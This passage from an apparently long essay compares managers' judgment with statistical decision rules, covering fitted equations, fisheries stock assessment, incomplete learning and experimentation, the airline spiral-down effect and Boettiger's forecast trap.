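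Armstrong cites Kunreuther's study as showing that a simple two-variable rule would have let the firm carry 25 percent less inventory while improving service. This is compatible with Kunreuther's own account, but the saving alone makes the method look better than it is. Kunreuther's findings suggest using the rule for the first plan and letting the manager revise it only when he has reliable new information.

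A rule fitted to a manager's past decisions can be more accurate than the manager in most weeks and still do worse overall, because it misses rare facts that the manager knows. Suppose that for the manager with a bias of 3 and an inconsistency of 4, a festival raises the right order by 40 units in one week out of 50. The manager hears about it and adds the 40, so the expected squared error stays at 25. A rule fitted to ordinary weeks has a squared error of 9 in the other 49 weeks, but in the festival week it orders 37 units too few. That week's squared error is 1,369, which brings the rule's average to about 36.

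The psychologist Paul Meehl called such facts "broken leg cues". A formula may predict a horse's chances well from its record, but anyone who sees that the horse has a broken leg should ignore the formula. Armstrong wrote in 2001 that no researcher had found such cues to be a serious problem in forecasting. The festival example suggests that studies could miss the problem because a short test may not include a festival week.

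A change in conditions can cause trouble even when the rule includes the right variables. Suppose a student in the herring game has only ever faced stocks between 3,000 and 4,000 tons, and that the equation

catch = 700 + 0.1 · stock

fits the student's harvests well. At 3,000 tons it gives a sensible catch of 1,000. If several bad years reduce the stock to 1,000 tons, it gives 800, four fifths of all the fish, when the best policy is to take none. The rule's own harvests help to push the stock into this range. An analyst can refit the rule to recent decisions as conditions change, but only if somebody is still making decisions worth copying.

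The analyst also needs a varied record, because the weights are imprecise when past conditions were all alike. If the record lacks variety, this method has an advantage over a model of the resource. An analyst can't easily test how a fish stock would regrow from a level it has never reached, but can ask an experienced manager what he would do at that level. Armstrong suggests using at least 20 invented cases or more than 100 real ones. More real cases are needed because the variables in real records often move together. The manager's answers reveal only what he believes, though, and he may never have seen a stock at that level either.

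### Evidence from single judgments

Much more evidence comes from studies in which people predict something once, such as a student's grades or whether a company will go bankrupt. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), has 249 tasks.) They measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 when judgments rise and fall exactly in step with outcomes and 0 when the two are unrelated. Apart from a usually small term for whatever linear equations miss, a judge's accuracy is

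accuracy = G · P · K

G measures how well the judge's weights match the real ones, and averaged 0.81. P measures how predictable the outcome is from the information given, and averaged 0.79. K measures how consistently the judge applies the weights, and averaged 0.80. An equation fitted to the judge is perfectly consistent, so K becomes 1 and the equation's accuracy is G · P. That accuracy averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges themselves.

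The gain from the equation was larger when outcomes were more predictable and when judges were inconsistent or inexperienced. It was smaller when people had to find the relevant information themselves, perhaps because they noticed things the equation did not include. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a proper test of such equations requires predicting new cases, and the averages they report do not come from such a test.

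Armstrong counted eleven direct comparisons between experts and equations fitted to those experts' judgments. The equations were more accurate in eight and about equal in two. The experts were more accurate in the remaining one, a study of 116 Israeli army interviewers who rated each recruit's probability of success. The correlation with recruits' later disciplinary problems was 0.230 for the interviewers' ratings and 0.216 for the equations. The interviewers favored independent recruits, and the equations applied this preference every time, although there is little reason to expect independence to prevent disciplinary problems.

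Armstrong cites an extensive review by Grove and Meehl (1996), which found that equations fitted to actual outcomes were at least as accurate as unaided judgment in most settings. When 13 managers predicted how many advertising pages *Time* magazine would sell in a year, equations fitted to their forecasts reduced the average error by 6.4 percent, but a model fitted to the real sales did better still. Armstrong therefore recommends fitting a model to an expert's judgments mainly when data on outcomes are missing or poor. An agency with a long and varied record of its fish stock would do better to fit a model to that record than to its managers' past decisions.

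Even the exact weights may not matter much. Dawes and Corrigan (1974) reanalyzed data from four studies and found that equations that weighted every factor equally were more accurate than those fitted to the judges' decisions. The judges had mainly contributed the choice of factors and the direction in which each one counts. That is enough to rank university applicants, but managers setting a harvest have to decide how many tons to take.

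For the same reason, these studies provide little evidence about the errors that did the most damage in the fishery games. Correlation ignores steady bias, so a judge who always guesses 3 units too high can still have a correlation of 1 with the true values. The students who managed herring lost most of their profit through this kind of error, by fishing at the wrong level. And in most of these studies, unlike in a fishery, one judgment does not affect the next case.

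### Averaging the model and the manager

Bowman's method discards everything in a manager's decisions that the equation cannot reproduce. If part of this remainder is knowledge, it may be better to average the manager's judgment with the equation's result. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) combined managers' forecasts with those of simple statistical models in five business situations. The combination always did better than either alone. On average, it raised the share of variation explained by 0.09, or 16 percent, over the better of the two. They also examined a rule of thumb that weights the two equally.

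Averaging helps only if the two make different errors. If their errors have standard deviations s and m and a correlation of r, and neither is biased, the average has an expected squared error of

(s² + m² + 2r·s·m) / 4

If the model's errors and the manager's errors both have a standard deviation of 4, each alone has a mean squared error of 16. The average of the two has a mean squared error of 8 if their errors are unrelated, 12 if the correlation is 0.5, and 16 if they always make the same mistakes. Averaging can also make the result worse when one is much less accurate than the other. If the errors are unrelated and have standard deviations of 4 for the model and 8 for the manager, the average has a mean squared error of 20, compared with 16 for the model alone. For unrelated errors, an equally weighted average is less accurate than the better of the two once one standard deviation is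 more than about 1.7 times the other.

*Averaging Model Forecasts and Expert Forecasts* examines why averaging can work even though experts' forecasts tend to be biased. Biases cancel if they run in opposite directions. The paper splits each expert's forecast into a part that a fitted equation reproduces and a part that comes from intuition. Only the intuitive part can contain the kind of news that made Kunreuther's manager better than his rule.

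Blattberg and Hoch averaged forecasts, and averaging actions can give a different result. On Moxnes's overgrazed pasture, the best policy is to keep no reindeer in the first year, but the misleading adviser recommended 1,800. Averaging the two gives 900 reindeer, which eat 3.6 mm of lichen while about 4.8 mm grows. The lichen then gains only about 1.2 mm that year, instead of the 4.8 mm it would gain with no reindeer.

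## Why similar past decisions keep a correct model from learning

A model with the right equations can still recommend poor harvests if its data come from decisions that were all alike, as happened in some of the herring games. More data of the same kind help very little, and a short formula shows why.

### What a varied record is worth

Suppose that each decision x leads to an outcome

y = α + βx + noise

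For example, x might be an advertising budget and y the sales that follow. The intercept α is what the firm would sell without advertising, and the slope β is the effect of one more unit of advertising. An analyst who fits a straight line by least squares gets an estimate b, which misses the true slope by

b − β = Σ(x − x̄)·noise / Σ(x − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average decision. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent from one decision to the next, then

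variance of b = σ² / Σ(x − x̄)²

More decisions improve the estimate of the slope only by adding to the sum of squared deviations. If a thousand decisions are identical, that sum is zero and the slope can't be estimated.

If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a record contains eight decisions, four at +1 and four at −1, the squared deviations from the mean sum to 8 and the standard error of the slope is 1/√8, or about 0.35. If the decisions are at +0.1 and −0.1 instead, the sum is only 0.08 and the standard error is about 3.5. With a true slope of 1, the first record will usually show that the effect is positive, while the second will typically be compatible with slopes from about −6 to 8. Matching the first record's precision with the smaller variations would take 800 decisions, or 800 years for a fisheries agency that decides once a year.

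The formula assumes that decisions do not depend on earlier outcomes. A manager who keeps re-estimating the model breaks this assumption. This makes the statistical analysis harder, but the sum of squared deviations still measures how much information the record contains about the slope.

### Escapements that hardly vary

In a fishery, x is the escapement, the number of fish left after harvest. Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, point out that the Ricker curve becomes a straight line when the logarithm of next year's stock per remaining fish is plotted against the escapement. A constant-escapement rule holds x fixed, which is the worst choice for estimating that line. Walters and Hilborn warned that a manager who follows the policy that looks best may bring the fishery to a level that is not the best and does not produce the data needed to discover this.

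The fishery from the first section, with b1 = 2 and b2 = 0.0002, shows how large the effect is. At the best escapement of 1,967 tons, one percent more escapement brings 0.72 percent more fish the next year. Suppose process noise has a standard deviation of 20 percent and an analyst estimates this 0.72 from 20 years of data. The table gives the approximate standard error under four policies and the average catch lost under each, compared with keeping escapement at exactly 1,967 tons.

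| Policy | Typical variation in escapement | Standard error | Catch given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant escapement, missed slightly | 5% | 0.89 | under 1% |
| Constant escapement, missed by more | 20% | 0.22 | 3% |
| 30 percent of the stock every year | 29% | 0.16 | 6% |
| Ten years near 1,200 tons, ten near 3,200 | 50% | 0.09 | 17% |

The standard error of 0.89 is too large to distinguish a stock that would be just as large next year with fewer spawners from one that would shrink in proportion to them. The two stocks should be harvested very differently. Bad years push the stock below the target only about once in 23 years, and usually by less than 10 percent, so they add little variation to the data.

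Taking a fixed share does much better, since every good or bad year changes the amount of fish left in the water. Most students in the herring game fished this way. For a manager who knows the curve, the fixed share is slightly inferior, but for one who still has to estimate it, the lost 6 percent buys a good deal of information. (In a record this short, the estimate also tends to be somewhat too low, because each year's noise affects the next year's escapement.)

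Most fisheries had gone through a period of uncontrolled growth and obvious overfishing, which left data on a wide range of stock sizes. Walters and Hilborn saw this as one reason for optimism, but such data may become less relevant with age because the environment may have changed or fishing may have altered the genetic makeup of the stock. An analyst can allow for this by giving older observations less weight. If each year's data get 90 percent of the weight of the next year's, a 20-year-old observation has only 12 percent of the weight of a new one, so even very informative early data gradually stop helping.

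### Which fishing histories are informative

Real stock assessments estimate more than one slope. They combine catches, surveys and fish ages to estimate how large the stock is now and how it responds to fishing. In *What makes fisheries data informative?* (2007), Magnusson and Hilborn used simulated fisheries, whose true values they knew, to study which fishing histories make this possible. *Informative Data and Uncertainty in Stock Assessment* (Magnusson, 2016) summarizes the results for four kinds of history.

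The two informative histories were a "one-way trip", in which the stock declines steadily under fishing, and a history with good contrast, in which the stock and the harvest rate have each been both high and low. The two uninformative ones were a status quo, in which little changes, and a history that covers only the rebuilding of a depleted stock.

The steady decline was no less informative than good contrast. Magnusson explains this with the saying that the more fish you catch, the better you know how many there were. If a fleet removes 10,000 tons and the survey index drops by half, the stock must have been about 20,000 tons, ignoring growth. When a stock recovers under light fishing, we can see from the index that it has doubled, but without a large known catch, we can't tell whether it grew from 5,000 to 10,000 tons or from 50,000 to 100,000.

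To set a good harvest, the analyst needs to know, besides the size of the stock, how well it reproduces when it is small, which fisheries scientists call steepness, and how many fish die of natural causes. Magnusson's thesis (2016), *Informative Data and Uncertainty in Fisheries Stock Assessment*, found that analysts can estimate steepness only from data that include years with very few spawners, and natural mortality only from data that include both heavy and light fishing. It therefore describes the most informative history as one with high and low stocks and high and low harvest rates. A manager who has always fished sensibly will have no record of very low stocks or very heavy fishing.

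For Icelandic saithe, a relative of cod, Magnusson's main model assumed a natural mortality rate of 0.2, meaning that 18 percent of the fish die each year from causes other than fishing. When he had the computer estimate the rate instead, the result was 0.57, or 43 percent. Long-term advice depends strongly on this number. All the statistical methods he tested produced confidence intervals that were too narrow, so an analyst may not notice how uninformative a record is.

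### A rule that stops producing evidence

In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) proved that, for a very large class of rules, the estimates settle on wrong values because the decisions stop producing informative data. This is known as incomplete learning. New data then does not correct the estimates, so the decisions stay similar and the record does not become more varied.

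Their manager doesn't know α and β, but conditions are otherwise ideal. The equation y = α + βx + noise is correct and never changes, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The manager starts with a normally distributed belief about α and β that rules out no values, updates it by Bayes' rule after every outcome, and bases the next decision on the updated belief.

In the main example, a firm pays x²/2 for advertising x and gains average sales of y = α + βx. If it believes the slope is b, its best choice is x = b. Suppose α and β are both 10. The best choice is then x = 10, which brings average sales of 110 and a profit of 60. Now suppose the firm believes the intercept is 35 and the slope is 5. It chooses x = 5 and expects sales of 35 + 5·5 = 60. True average sales are 10 + 10·5, also 60. The firm's forecasts are right on average, but it earns only 47.5 because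 it credits its ordinary business with sales that the advertising produced. Every slope has an intercept that makes the firm's forecasts right on average, so there is a curve of wrong beliefs that its own results would never contradict.

A firm will not necessarily end up with one of these beliefs just because they exist. Noise keeps changing the estimates a little, each change moves the budget, and two different budgets are in principle enough to identify both parameters. Whether the firm learns the truth depends on how much total variation in the budget these changes produce.

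Let D be the gap between the next decision and the average of past ones, and let V be the precision of the slope, which is one divided by its variance. Each decision raises V by roughly D². For the advertiser, once it has a long record and its beliefs are close to the truth, the gap changes by approximately

next D = (1 + noise/V) · D

The factor in parentheses averages one, but the gap still tends to shrink. With V = 4 and noise of +1 followed by −1, the gap is multiplied by 1.25 and then by 0.75, which leaves 94 percent of it. A smaller gap produces less information, so the estimate changes less and the next decision stays closer to the average.

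The total information can then be finite even though the firm never stops adjusting its budget. If the gap starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% each time, the decisions add at most about 5.3 to V in total, however long the firm continues. The gap actually shrinks more slowly as V grows, but Kaji and colleagues prove that it still shrinks fast enough to keep V bounded.

The result holds for any rule that changes smoothly with the manager's beliefs and meets one further condition. Let h(a, b) be the decision of a manager who is certain that the intercept is a and the slope is b. The condition is

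∂h/∂b ≠ h · ∂h/∂a

If the believed value of b rises by a small amount and that of a falls by h times that amount, the predicted outcome of the current decision stays the same, so repeating that decision can't show which beliefs are right. The condition requires that such a change in beliefs would still change the decision. The advertiser meets it because its budget depends on b alone. A seller who sets the most profitable price and a firm that spends a base amount plus a multiple of the estimated return also meet it, except at a few parameter values.

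When the condition holds, the probability of ever learning the true slope is zero for almost every value that slope could have. Kaji and colleagues note that, oddly, a manager who knows the theorem can be certain from the start that they will end up with a wrong slope.

They also simulated 2,000 advertisers who all began with the same belief, which was correct on average, and who differed only in the noise they encountered. After 5,000 decisions, the estimates had almost stopped changing and lay close to the curve of wrong beliefs. Fifty-six percent of the advertisers overestimated what they would sell without advertising, and 44 percent underestimated it.

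The size of the error in the final estimate matters more to a manager than whether the estimate is exactly right, but the theorem does not determine that size. The advertiser's loss is half the square of its error in the slope. A firm that settles on a slope of 9 when the true slope is 10 loses less than 1 percent of its profit, while one that settles on 5 loses 21 percent. Incomplete learning is therefore consistent with the good results of fitted models in the herring game, where a rough estimate was usually enough. It is dangerous mainly when the early data happen to lead the manager far from the best decision.

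### Managers who value information

The advertiser in this example looks only at the current period, as in passive optimization. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, considered a manager who maximizes total discounted payoff, taking into account everything that experiments will teach. This manager also ends up with a wrong slope, again apart from exceptional parameter values, if the discount factor is below one, meaning that later payoffs count for even slightly less than current ones.

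The reason is that experiments stop being worth their cost. In the advertising example, uncertainty about the slope costs the firm 1/(2V) per period on average. Suppose that the firm's best-looking budget equals its past average, and that it moves away from this budget by d for one period. The move costs d²/2 now. It raises V by about d², which reduces the loss in every later period by about d²/(2V²). If δ is the discount factor, the experiment pays only as long as

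V² < δ/(1 − δ)

At a discount rate of 3 percent, δ is about 0.97 and the limit for V is about 5.8, which corresponds to a standard error of 0.42. Once V exceeds this limit, the firm does better by accepting the remaining error. A more patient firm experiments for longer, but for any fixed δ below one, it should eventually stop.

In simulations by Kaji and colleagues, wrong beliefs barely changed. The true slope was 1, but after 1,000 periods, firms that started with an estimate of 0.5 had a median estimate of 0.53, and firms that started at 1.5 had a median of 1.36. These results are weak evidence about patient managers, though, because the simulations used a discount factor of only 0.6. With that factor, the limit for V in the rough calculation above is about 1.2, and these firms started with a V of 4, so they had almost no reason to experiment.

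The conclusion changes only for a manager with unlimited patience, who cares about the average payoff over an infinite future. Such a manager can keep experimenting without lowering that average, as long as the total payoff lost to experiments grows more slowly than the number of decisions. This explains why computer scientists, who often judge learning algorithms by their long-run average payoff, can recommend methods that do find the truth. Walters and Hilborn similarly observed in 1975 that a fishery manager who did not discount the future would put all the emphasis on information for the distant future, however much this reduced near-term payoffs.

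### Where the result does not apply

Some decision rules do let a manager learn the slope. If a manager always chooses the x that should produce a fixed outcome, a change in beliefs that doesn't alter the current prediction doesn't alter the decision either, so the condition isn't met. Kaji and colleagues show that such a manager can learn the true slope with a probability close to one. The gaps between decisions still shrink, but slowly enough that the sum of their squares grows without limit. A dam operator who releases whatever amount should bring the reservoir to a set level follows such a rule, if the level responds linearly to the release.

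A decision rule that never responds to beliefs produces no variation in decisions. A firm that always spends its full advertising budget learns what sales are at that level of spending, but not how advertising affects them.

Kaji and colleagues assume a linear, stable system without competitors, in which a manager learns only from the outcomes of their own decisions. They note that outside data, compulsory experiments or naturally occurring variation could change the conclusion. Fisheries depart from these assumptions because regrowth is nonlinear, the stock carries over from one year to the next, and an agency can learn from research surveys and from similar stocks elsewhere. The theorem therefore does not prove that a fitted harvest rule must fail to learn. However, a constant-escapement rule comes closer to the theorem's conditions than a fixed share does, because it keeps most of the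 natural variation in the stock out of the escapement.

*Risk-Sensitive Learning and Pricing for Demand Response* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2016) studies an electric utility that pays customers to use less power at peak times and has to learn how they respond to the payment. The best payment rises and falls with the wholesale price of electricity. Khezeli and Bitar proved that if the wholesale price changes by at least some fixed amount every day, the payments vary enough for the utility to learn the response without experimenting. They call this costless exploration. It helps less when the price changes are small, because their upper limit on the utility's losses grows with one over the square of the smallest daily change.

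### Small deliberate changes

When the wholesale price is constant, the utility can create the variation itself. Under Khezeli and Bitar's rule, the utility offers the payment that seems best one day and a slightly different payment the next. The change on day t is proportional to t^(−1/4), so it falls to half its initial size by day 16 and to a tenth by day 10,000.

This rate is a compromise, because each change adds information and costs money in proportion to its square. If the changes never shrank, the utility would learn the slope quickly but keep paying for them forever. Changes proportional to 1/t would be cheap, but their squares add up to a finite total, so they could not guarantee that the utility ever learns the slope. With changes proportional to t^(−1/4) on every second day, the squares add up to roughly √T after T days. After 10,000 days, the total is about the same as for 100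 days of full-sized changes, and it continues to grow.

Khezeli and Bitar proved that under this rule the payments converge to the best ones. Compared with a utility that knows the customers' response from the start, the total loss over T days grows no faster than √T·log T, so the average daily loss approaches zero. In a simulation with 1,000 customers and 10,000 days, the changes began at 19 cents per kilowatt-hour, when the best payment was roughly 70 cents. Without these changes, the payment soon settled at a substantially wrong value, and the utility lost about the same amount every day after that.

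Experiments can also be rare instead of small. In *An Online Learning Approach to Buying and Selling Demand Response* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2017), a company buys reductions in consumption from households and sells them on the power market. It normally pays what looks best, but occasionally, at random, it pays 8 cents more than its past average. The probability of an experiment decreases with the square root of time, so a simulation of 2,500 periods had only about 19 experiments. Over 100 runs, the payments moved toward the best value. Without experiments, they again settled too early, and losses kept growing in proportion to time.

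These proofs limit losses over a long series of decisions, so the time involved depends on how often the manager decides. Ten thousand daily decisions take 27 years. A fisheries agency that decides once a year would need 10,000 years, and at a 3 percent discount rate it has little reason to care about most of them. It may also be unable to make small changes, because a fleet can easily miss its target by more than the intended change. Very noisy annual decisions call for fewer and larger experiments, which are harder to justify to the people who pay for them.

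### Experiments with fish stocks

Magnusson recommends that agencies consider fishing harder in some years than in others to generate informative data. Walters and Hilborn describe how to calculate the best size and timing of such changes for a salmon stock that follows a Ricker curve.

The best harvest depends on six quantities: the stock, the two estimated parameters, the uncertainty of each estimate, and how the two errors are related. The last three matter because they determine what can be learned from a new observation. If each quantity can take ten values, there are a million possible situations. In each one, the computer has to try ten harvests, with ten possible chance outcomes for each, which makes 100 million calculations for a single year. It has to repeat these for every year, working backward from the distant future. A model with three uncertain parameters has ten such quantities,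 and the same method would need a trillion calculations per year. Walters and Hilborn considered this too much for even the best computers of 1975. Finer steps or an age-structured model would require even more calculations.

They therefore solved two simpler cases, each with one parameter already known. Each solution took a computer about five hours.

In one case, the fishery is new, and the manager knows the unfished stock size but is unsure how fast a small stock grows. The manager would learn the most by fishing the stock down. Walters and Hilborn expected the best policy to include such an experiment, but it did so only when the estimated growth was already high. The calculation takes into account that if the stock turned out to grow slowly, the manager would have to close the fishery while it recovered.

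In the other case, managers have kept the number of spawners low for many years, as in many Pacific salmon fisheries. They know how a small stock grows but not how many fish the river can support. Leaving more spawners would help them find out, but this experiment was worth the lost catch only when the uncertainty was moderate, not when it was very large. In general, Walters and Hilborn found that managers should fish less than the best-fitting curve implies, unless that curve shows a very productive stock.

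Walters and Hilborn also examined the sockeye salmon fishery of the Fraser River in Canada, which has a very large run every fourth year and smaller ones in between. In the years between, managers had apparently limited the number of spawners because they believed that too many would crowd the spawning grounds and produce fewer young. The best-fitting Ricker curve was consistent with this belief, showing production falling above 2 million spawners. But a Beverton-Holt curve, which levels off without falling, was equally reasonable given the same data. The two curves differ mainly at spawner numbers that the managers' policy had prevented. Early records gave some reason to doubt the managers' belief, since the smaller runs had supported catches of about 4 million fish a year before rockslides blocked the river in the 1910s. Their calculation favored letting more fish spawn as an experiment.

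Here the potential gain was large, and the experiment carried little biological risk because it meant fishing less. Fishing a healthy stock down to see how it recovers would provide the low-stock data that Magnusson found necessary for estimating steepness, but a mistake could do lasting damage. Surveys and age samples reduce some of the uncertainty without this risk, though they can't show how a stock grows at a size it has never had.

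### Whether human inconsistency helps

Removing a manager's inconsistency can improve each decision but, judging by the precision formula, it also makes estimates of the stock's response less precise. In the table above, a manager who misses the escapement target by about 20 percent in either direction loses 3 percent of the catch, but the resulting data give an estimate four times as precise as the data from a manager who misses by 5 percent. A fitted-model rule that replaces an inconsistent manager would start with a varied record but stop adding variation to it.

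This is an inference from the formula. None of the studies described here tested whether a model learns more from an inconsistent manager's decisions than from a consistent one's over a long period. The herring game comes closest, but the researchers did not deliberately vary the students' consistency.

Human inconsistency is also probably less informative than planned changes. People may not vary their decisions much, as the many repeated entries in the herring game suggest. The information is useful only if someone records the decisions and fits a model to them. Unaided managers who do neither may get worse results from varying their decisions without learning much from it.

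The larger problem is that managers may have reasons for their deviations. Suppose a manager correctly expects some years to be 20 percent better than average for young fish, and leaves 20 percent more spawners in those years. The larger stocks that follow are partly due to the good conditions, but an analyst who doesn't know about the manager's forecasts will attribute the whole increase to the spawners. In the fishery above, the estimated response would be about 1.72 instead of 0.72, and more data of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong estimate. Private information can therefore improve a manager's decisions while making the data from them misleading. Changes chosen at random, as in the electricity example, avoid this problem because they are unrelated to the manager's expectations.

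## Proofs and simulations of management with a wrong model

Even with the right equations, a manager can stop learning because past decisions were too similar. If the equations are wrong, the manager's decisions can get steadily worse as learning continues. Some badly wrong models still lead to nearly perfect decisions.

In the proofs and simulations that explain this difference, researchers compare a rule based on a wrong model with the best possible rule or with other rules. They can find out how much is lost by using a wrong model and why, but not whether a person would have done better, because no people take part.

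### The spiral-down effect in airline booking

Airlines sell seats on the same flight at different fares. Many low-fare customers book early, so the airline holds back some seats, called the protection level, for customers who will pay more later. The standard formula, Littlewood's rule, is the newsvendor rule applied to seats. The cost of protecting a seat is the low fare, f2, and the price is the high fare, f1, so the best protection level L is the one at which

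P(high-fare demand ≤ L) = 1 − f2/f1

If the fares are $200 and $100, the airline should protect enough seats to meet high-fare demand on half of its flights.

The rule assumes that high-fare demand does not depend on which other tickets are for sale. But some customers who would pay the high fare if necessary buy a cheap ticket when one is available. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyzes what happens when an airline ignores this and re-estimates demand after every flight.

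Suppose a plane has 100 seats and each flight attracts 90 customers, all of whom would pay $200 if necessary. The airline starts by protecting 60 seats, so it offers 40 cheap tickets. The first 40 customers buy those, and the other 50 pay the high fare. The airline concludes from these 50 sales that high-fare demand is 50, so it protects 50 seats on the next flight. It then offers ten more cheap tickets, and ten more customers buy them.

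| Flight | Seats protected | Low-fare sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $14,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | $13,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 20 | $11,000 |
| 7 | 0 | 90 | 0 | $9,000 |

On each of the first six flights, ten protected seats stay empty, so the airline seems to be protecting too many. By the seventh flight, it earns half of the $18,000 it could make by selling no cheap tickets. Averaging over all past flights only slows the decline, so that the protection level takes 83 flights to drop from 60 seats to 10.

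Cooper and colleagues proved under what conditions this spiral occurs. In a conference paper with the same title, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) give an example with random demand. The plane again has 100 seats, and the fares are 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who will pay only the low fare arrive first, followed by 50 flexible customers and then 50 who want only high-fare tickets. The airline's model leaves out the flexible group and assumes 75 customers in each of the other two groups.

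Using this model, the airline would protect 70 seats, while the best number is 95. This mistake alone lowers expected revenue only from 96.5 to about 91, but updating the model lowers it much further. The airline records only high-fare sales, which can hardly ever exceed the number of protected seats. Under Littlewood's rule, the airline should cover high-fare demand on only 30 percent of flights at these fares, but in the sales record it appears to have covered that demand on nearly every flight. It therefore keeps lowering the protection level. In ten simulated series of flights, the level fell to the worst possible value, which brings in only about 71. A manager who had used the wrong model once and then ignored all new data would have earned about 91.

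### A wrong model that allows for switching

The airline's model failed because it left out the effect of the airline's own decisions on its sales. A model that includes this effect can do well even if it gets the details wrong. Cooper and Li (2012), in *On the Use of Buy Up as a Model of Customer Choice*, studied a model in which every customer who cannot get a cheap ticket buys an expensive one with the same fixed probability. The airline re-estimates this probability as it collects data. They assumed that real customers behave in ways that no value of the probability can reproduce. Under some further assumptions, they proved that the estimates and the booking limits converge. They then compared the resulting revenue with that of an airline that knows how its customers behave, and found that the wrong model often worked reasonably well.

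This can happen in a modified version of the 90-customer example. Suppose that 45 customers book early and would each pay $200 with 40 percent probability, and 45 book late and would each pay it with 90 percent probability. The best policy is to sell cheap tickets only to the early customers, which brings in $12,600 on average. An airline that assumes one probability for everyone will estimate it at 90 percent if it refuses cheap tickets only to late customers, and at 65 percent if it refuses them to everyone. Under either estimate, refusing a customer a cheap ticket brings in more than $100 on average, so the airline stops selling cheap tickets. It then earns an average of $11,700, or 93 percent of the best revenue. An airline that treated high-fare sales as high-fare demand would again end up selling only cheap tickets and would earn $9,000.

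The result depends on how wrong the model is. If only 20 percent of the early customers would pay the high fare, the same reasoning leaves the airline with 79 percent of the best revenue. Cooper and Li stress that users of a wrong model need to understand how its estimates vary with their decisions.

In Eijken's student thesis, *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2009), allowing for switching reduced the spiral in simulations of a widely used booking method but did not eliminate it. Eijken also warns against treating the absence of a spiral as success, since a method can avoid one and still earn little.

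### Better forecasts and worse harvests

An airline caught in the spiral could discover its mistake by comparing forecasts from several models. But Boettiger constructed fishery cases in which such a comparison leads the manager to the worse model, a problem he calls the forecast trap. He scored each forecast against later observations, so the problem is not overfitting, where a model matches old data but predicts new data badly.

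The simulated system in his first case has three competing species of herring, and the striped bass and cormorants that eat them. The manager can count only the bass and the cormorants. At the start, the manager has to choose a fixed fishing effort for herring and another for bass. Half of the score depends on the cormorants and a quarter on each catch.

Model A combines the three herring species into one but represents the food web correctly. It accurately predicts bass and cormorant numbers well into the future. Model B leaves out the link between bass and herring, and it overestimates bass numbers and underestimates cormorant numbers. Yet the fishing effort that is best under model B achieves almost the maximum score, while the best effort under model A achieves 38 percent of the maximum. Under model A's policy, both species decline steadily, as the model predicts, so the manager has no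 obvious reason to doubt the model.

Boettiger uses this case as an illustration and does not work out exactly why model B's errors do so little harm. His second case is simple enough to explain.

### Where the growth curve peaks

In the second case, the manager sets a yearly quota for one species and chooses between two logistic growth curves. Boettiger ran 100 simulations of 100 years each. Model 2 forecast the stock much better than model 1, both with and without fishing, but its quotas led to a smaller stock and lower income. Boettiger's earlier manuscript of the paper gives the equations. If S is the escapement, the yearly growth is

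- true curve: 0.002·S⁴·(1 − S/10)
- model 1: 2·S·(1 − S/16)
- model 2: 0.5·S·(1 − S/10)

| Escapement | True growth | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 3.50 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 6.88 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.64 | 8.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0 | 7.50 | 0 |

Model 1's predictions are absurd at every stock size, but this doesn't affect the quota, because the best escapement depends only on where the growth curve has the right slope. At Boettiger's discount rate of about 1 percent, that point is almost at the curve's peak. The true curve and model 1 both peak at 8 units, so they lead to the same policy. Model 2 peaks at 5 and leads the manager to overfish. With its target of 4.9, the steady catch is 0.59 units a year, 36 percent of the possible 1.64.

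A logistic curve always peaks at half the unfished stock. Anyone who has watched this stock settle at 10 units without fishing will choose a logistic curve that also settles at 10 and therefore peaks at 5. Model 1 has the right peak only because its unfished stock is 16 instead of 10.

Boettiger's equations suggest that a manager using model 2 would at first see signs of a problem, although he says there would be little indication of one. Model 2 predicts a steady catch of about 1.25 units, and the fleet gets 0.59. Process noise could hide the gap in a single year but not for long. However, the manager can easily explain the gap away, since halving the growth rate in model 2 makes its predictions nearly right at this stock size. The manager then concludes that the fishery is unproductive and, because the revised curve still peaks at 5, continues to overfish it.

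The wrong curves in Holden and Ellner's herring game did well, but Boettiger's true curve is unusual. It peaks at 80 percent of the unfished stock and produces only 38 percent of its maximum at half the unfished stock. Hilborn found that real fisheries generally produce at least 80 percent of their maximum at that level. Boettiger's example proves that the trap exists, but he acknowledges that such examples cannot show how common it is.

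It also doesn't support relying on intuition. Under the true curve, the stock never grows by more than about 21 percent a year, so anyone who takes more than 17 percent of it every year will eventually destroy it. A person who had learned to take 30 percent, which was close to ideal in the herring game, would wipe out this stock, while Model 2 would at least have kept the fishery going.

### When learning lowers the catch

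Boettiger also let the manager learn. The manager begins 99 percent certain of model 1, updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each observation, and sets the quota accordingly. A single observation makes the manager almost certain of model 2. The catch and the stock then stay far below what they would have been without learning.

He repeated this with 42 logistic curves that covered a wide range of growth rates and unfished stock sizes. A manager who learned from two models earned 58 percent less than one who used model 1 throughout, and a manager who learned from 42 models earned 32 percent less. The paper reports these results as a value of information (the payoff with learning minus the payoff without it) of −58 percent and −32 percent. The negative values do not mean that the fishery lost money.

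The earlier manuscript reports a larger loss in the two-model case, with the learning manager earning only 31 percent as much as one who used model 1. The equations give a steady catch of 36 percent, which is between this figure and the later 42 percent, so a loss of roughly this size is plausible.

However, the comparison puts learning at a disadvantage, because the manager starts out nearly certain of the one model that happens to give the right quota. In a real fishery, nobody could know which wrong model would do so. A manager who started with model 2 would have lost nothing by learning, and one who started with a worse model could have gained. The result shows that new data can make decisions worse, but not that managers should ignore data in general.

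### Rules learned inside a simulator

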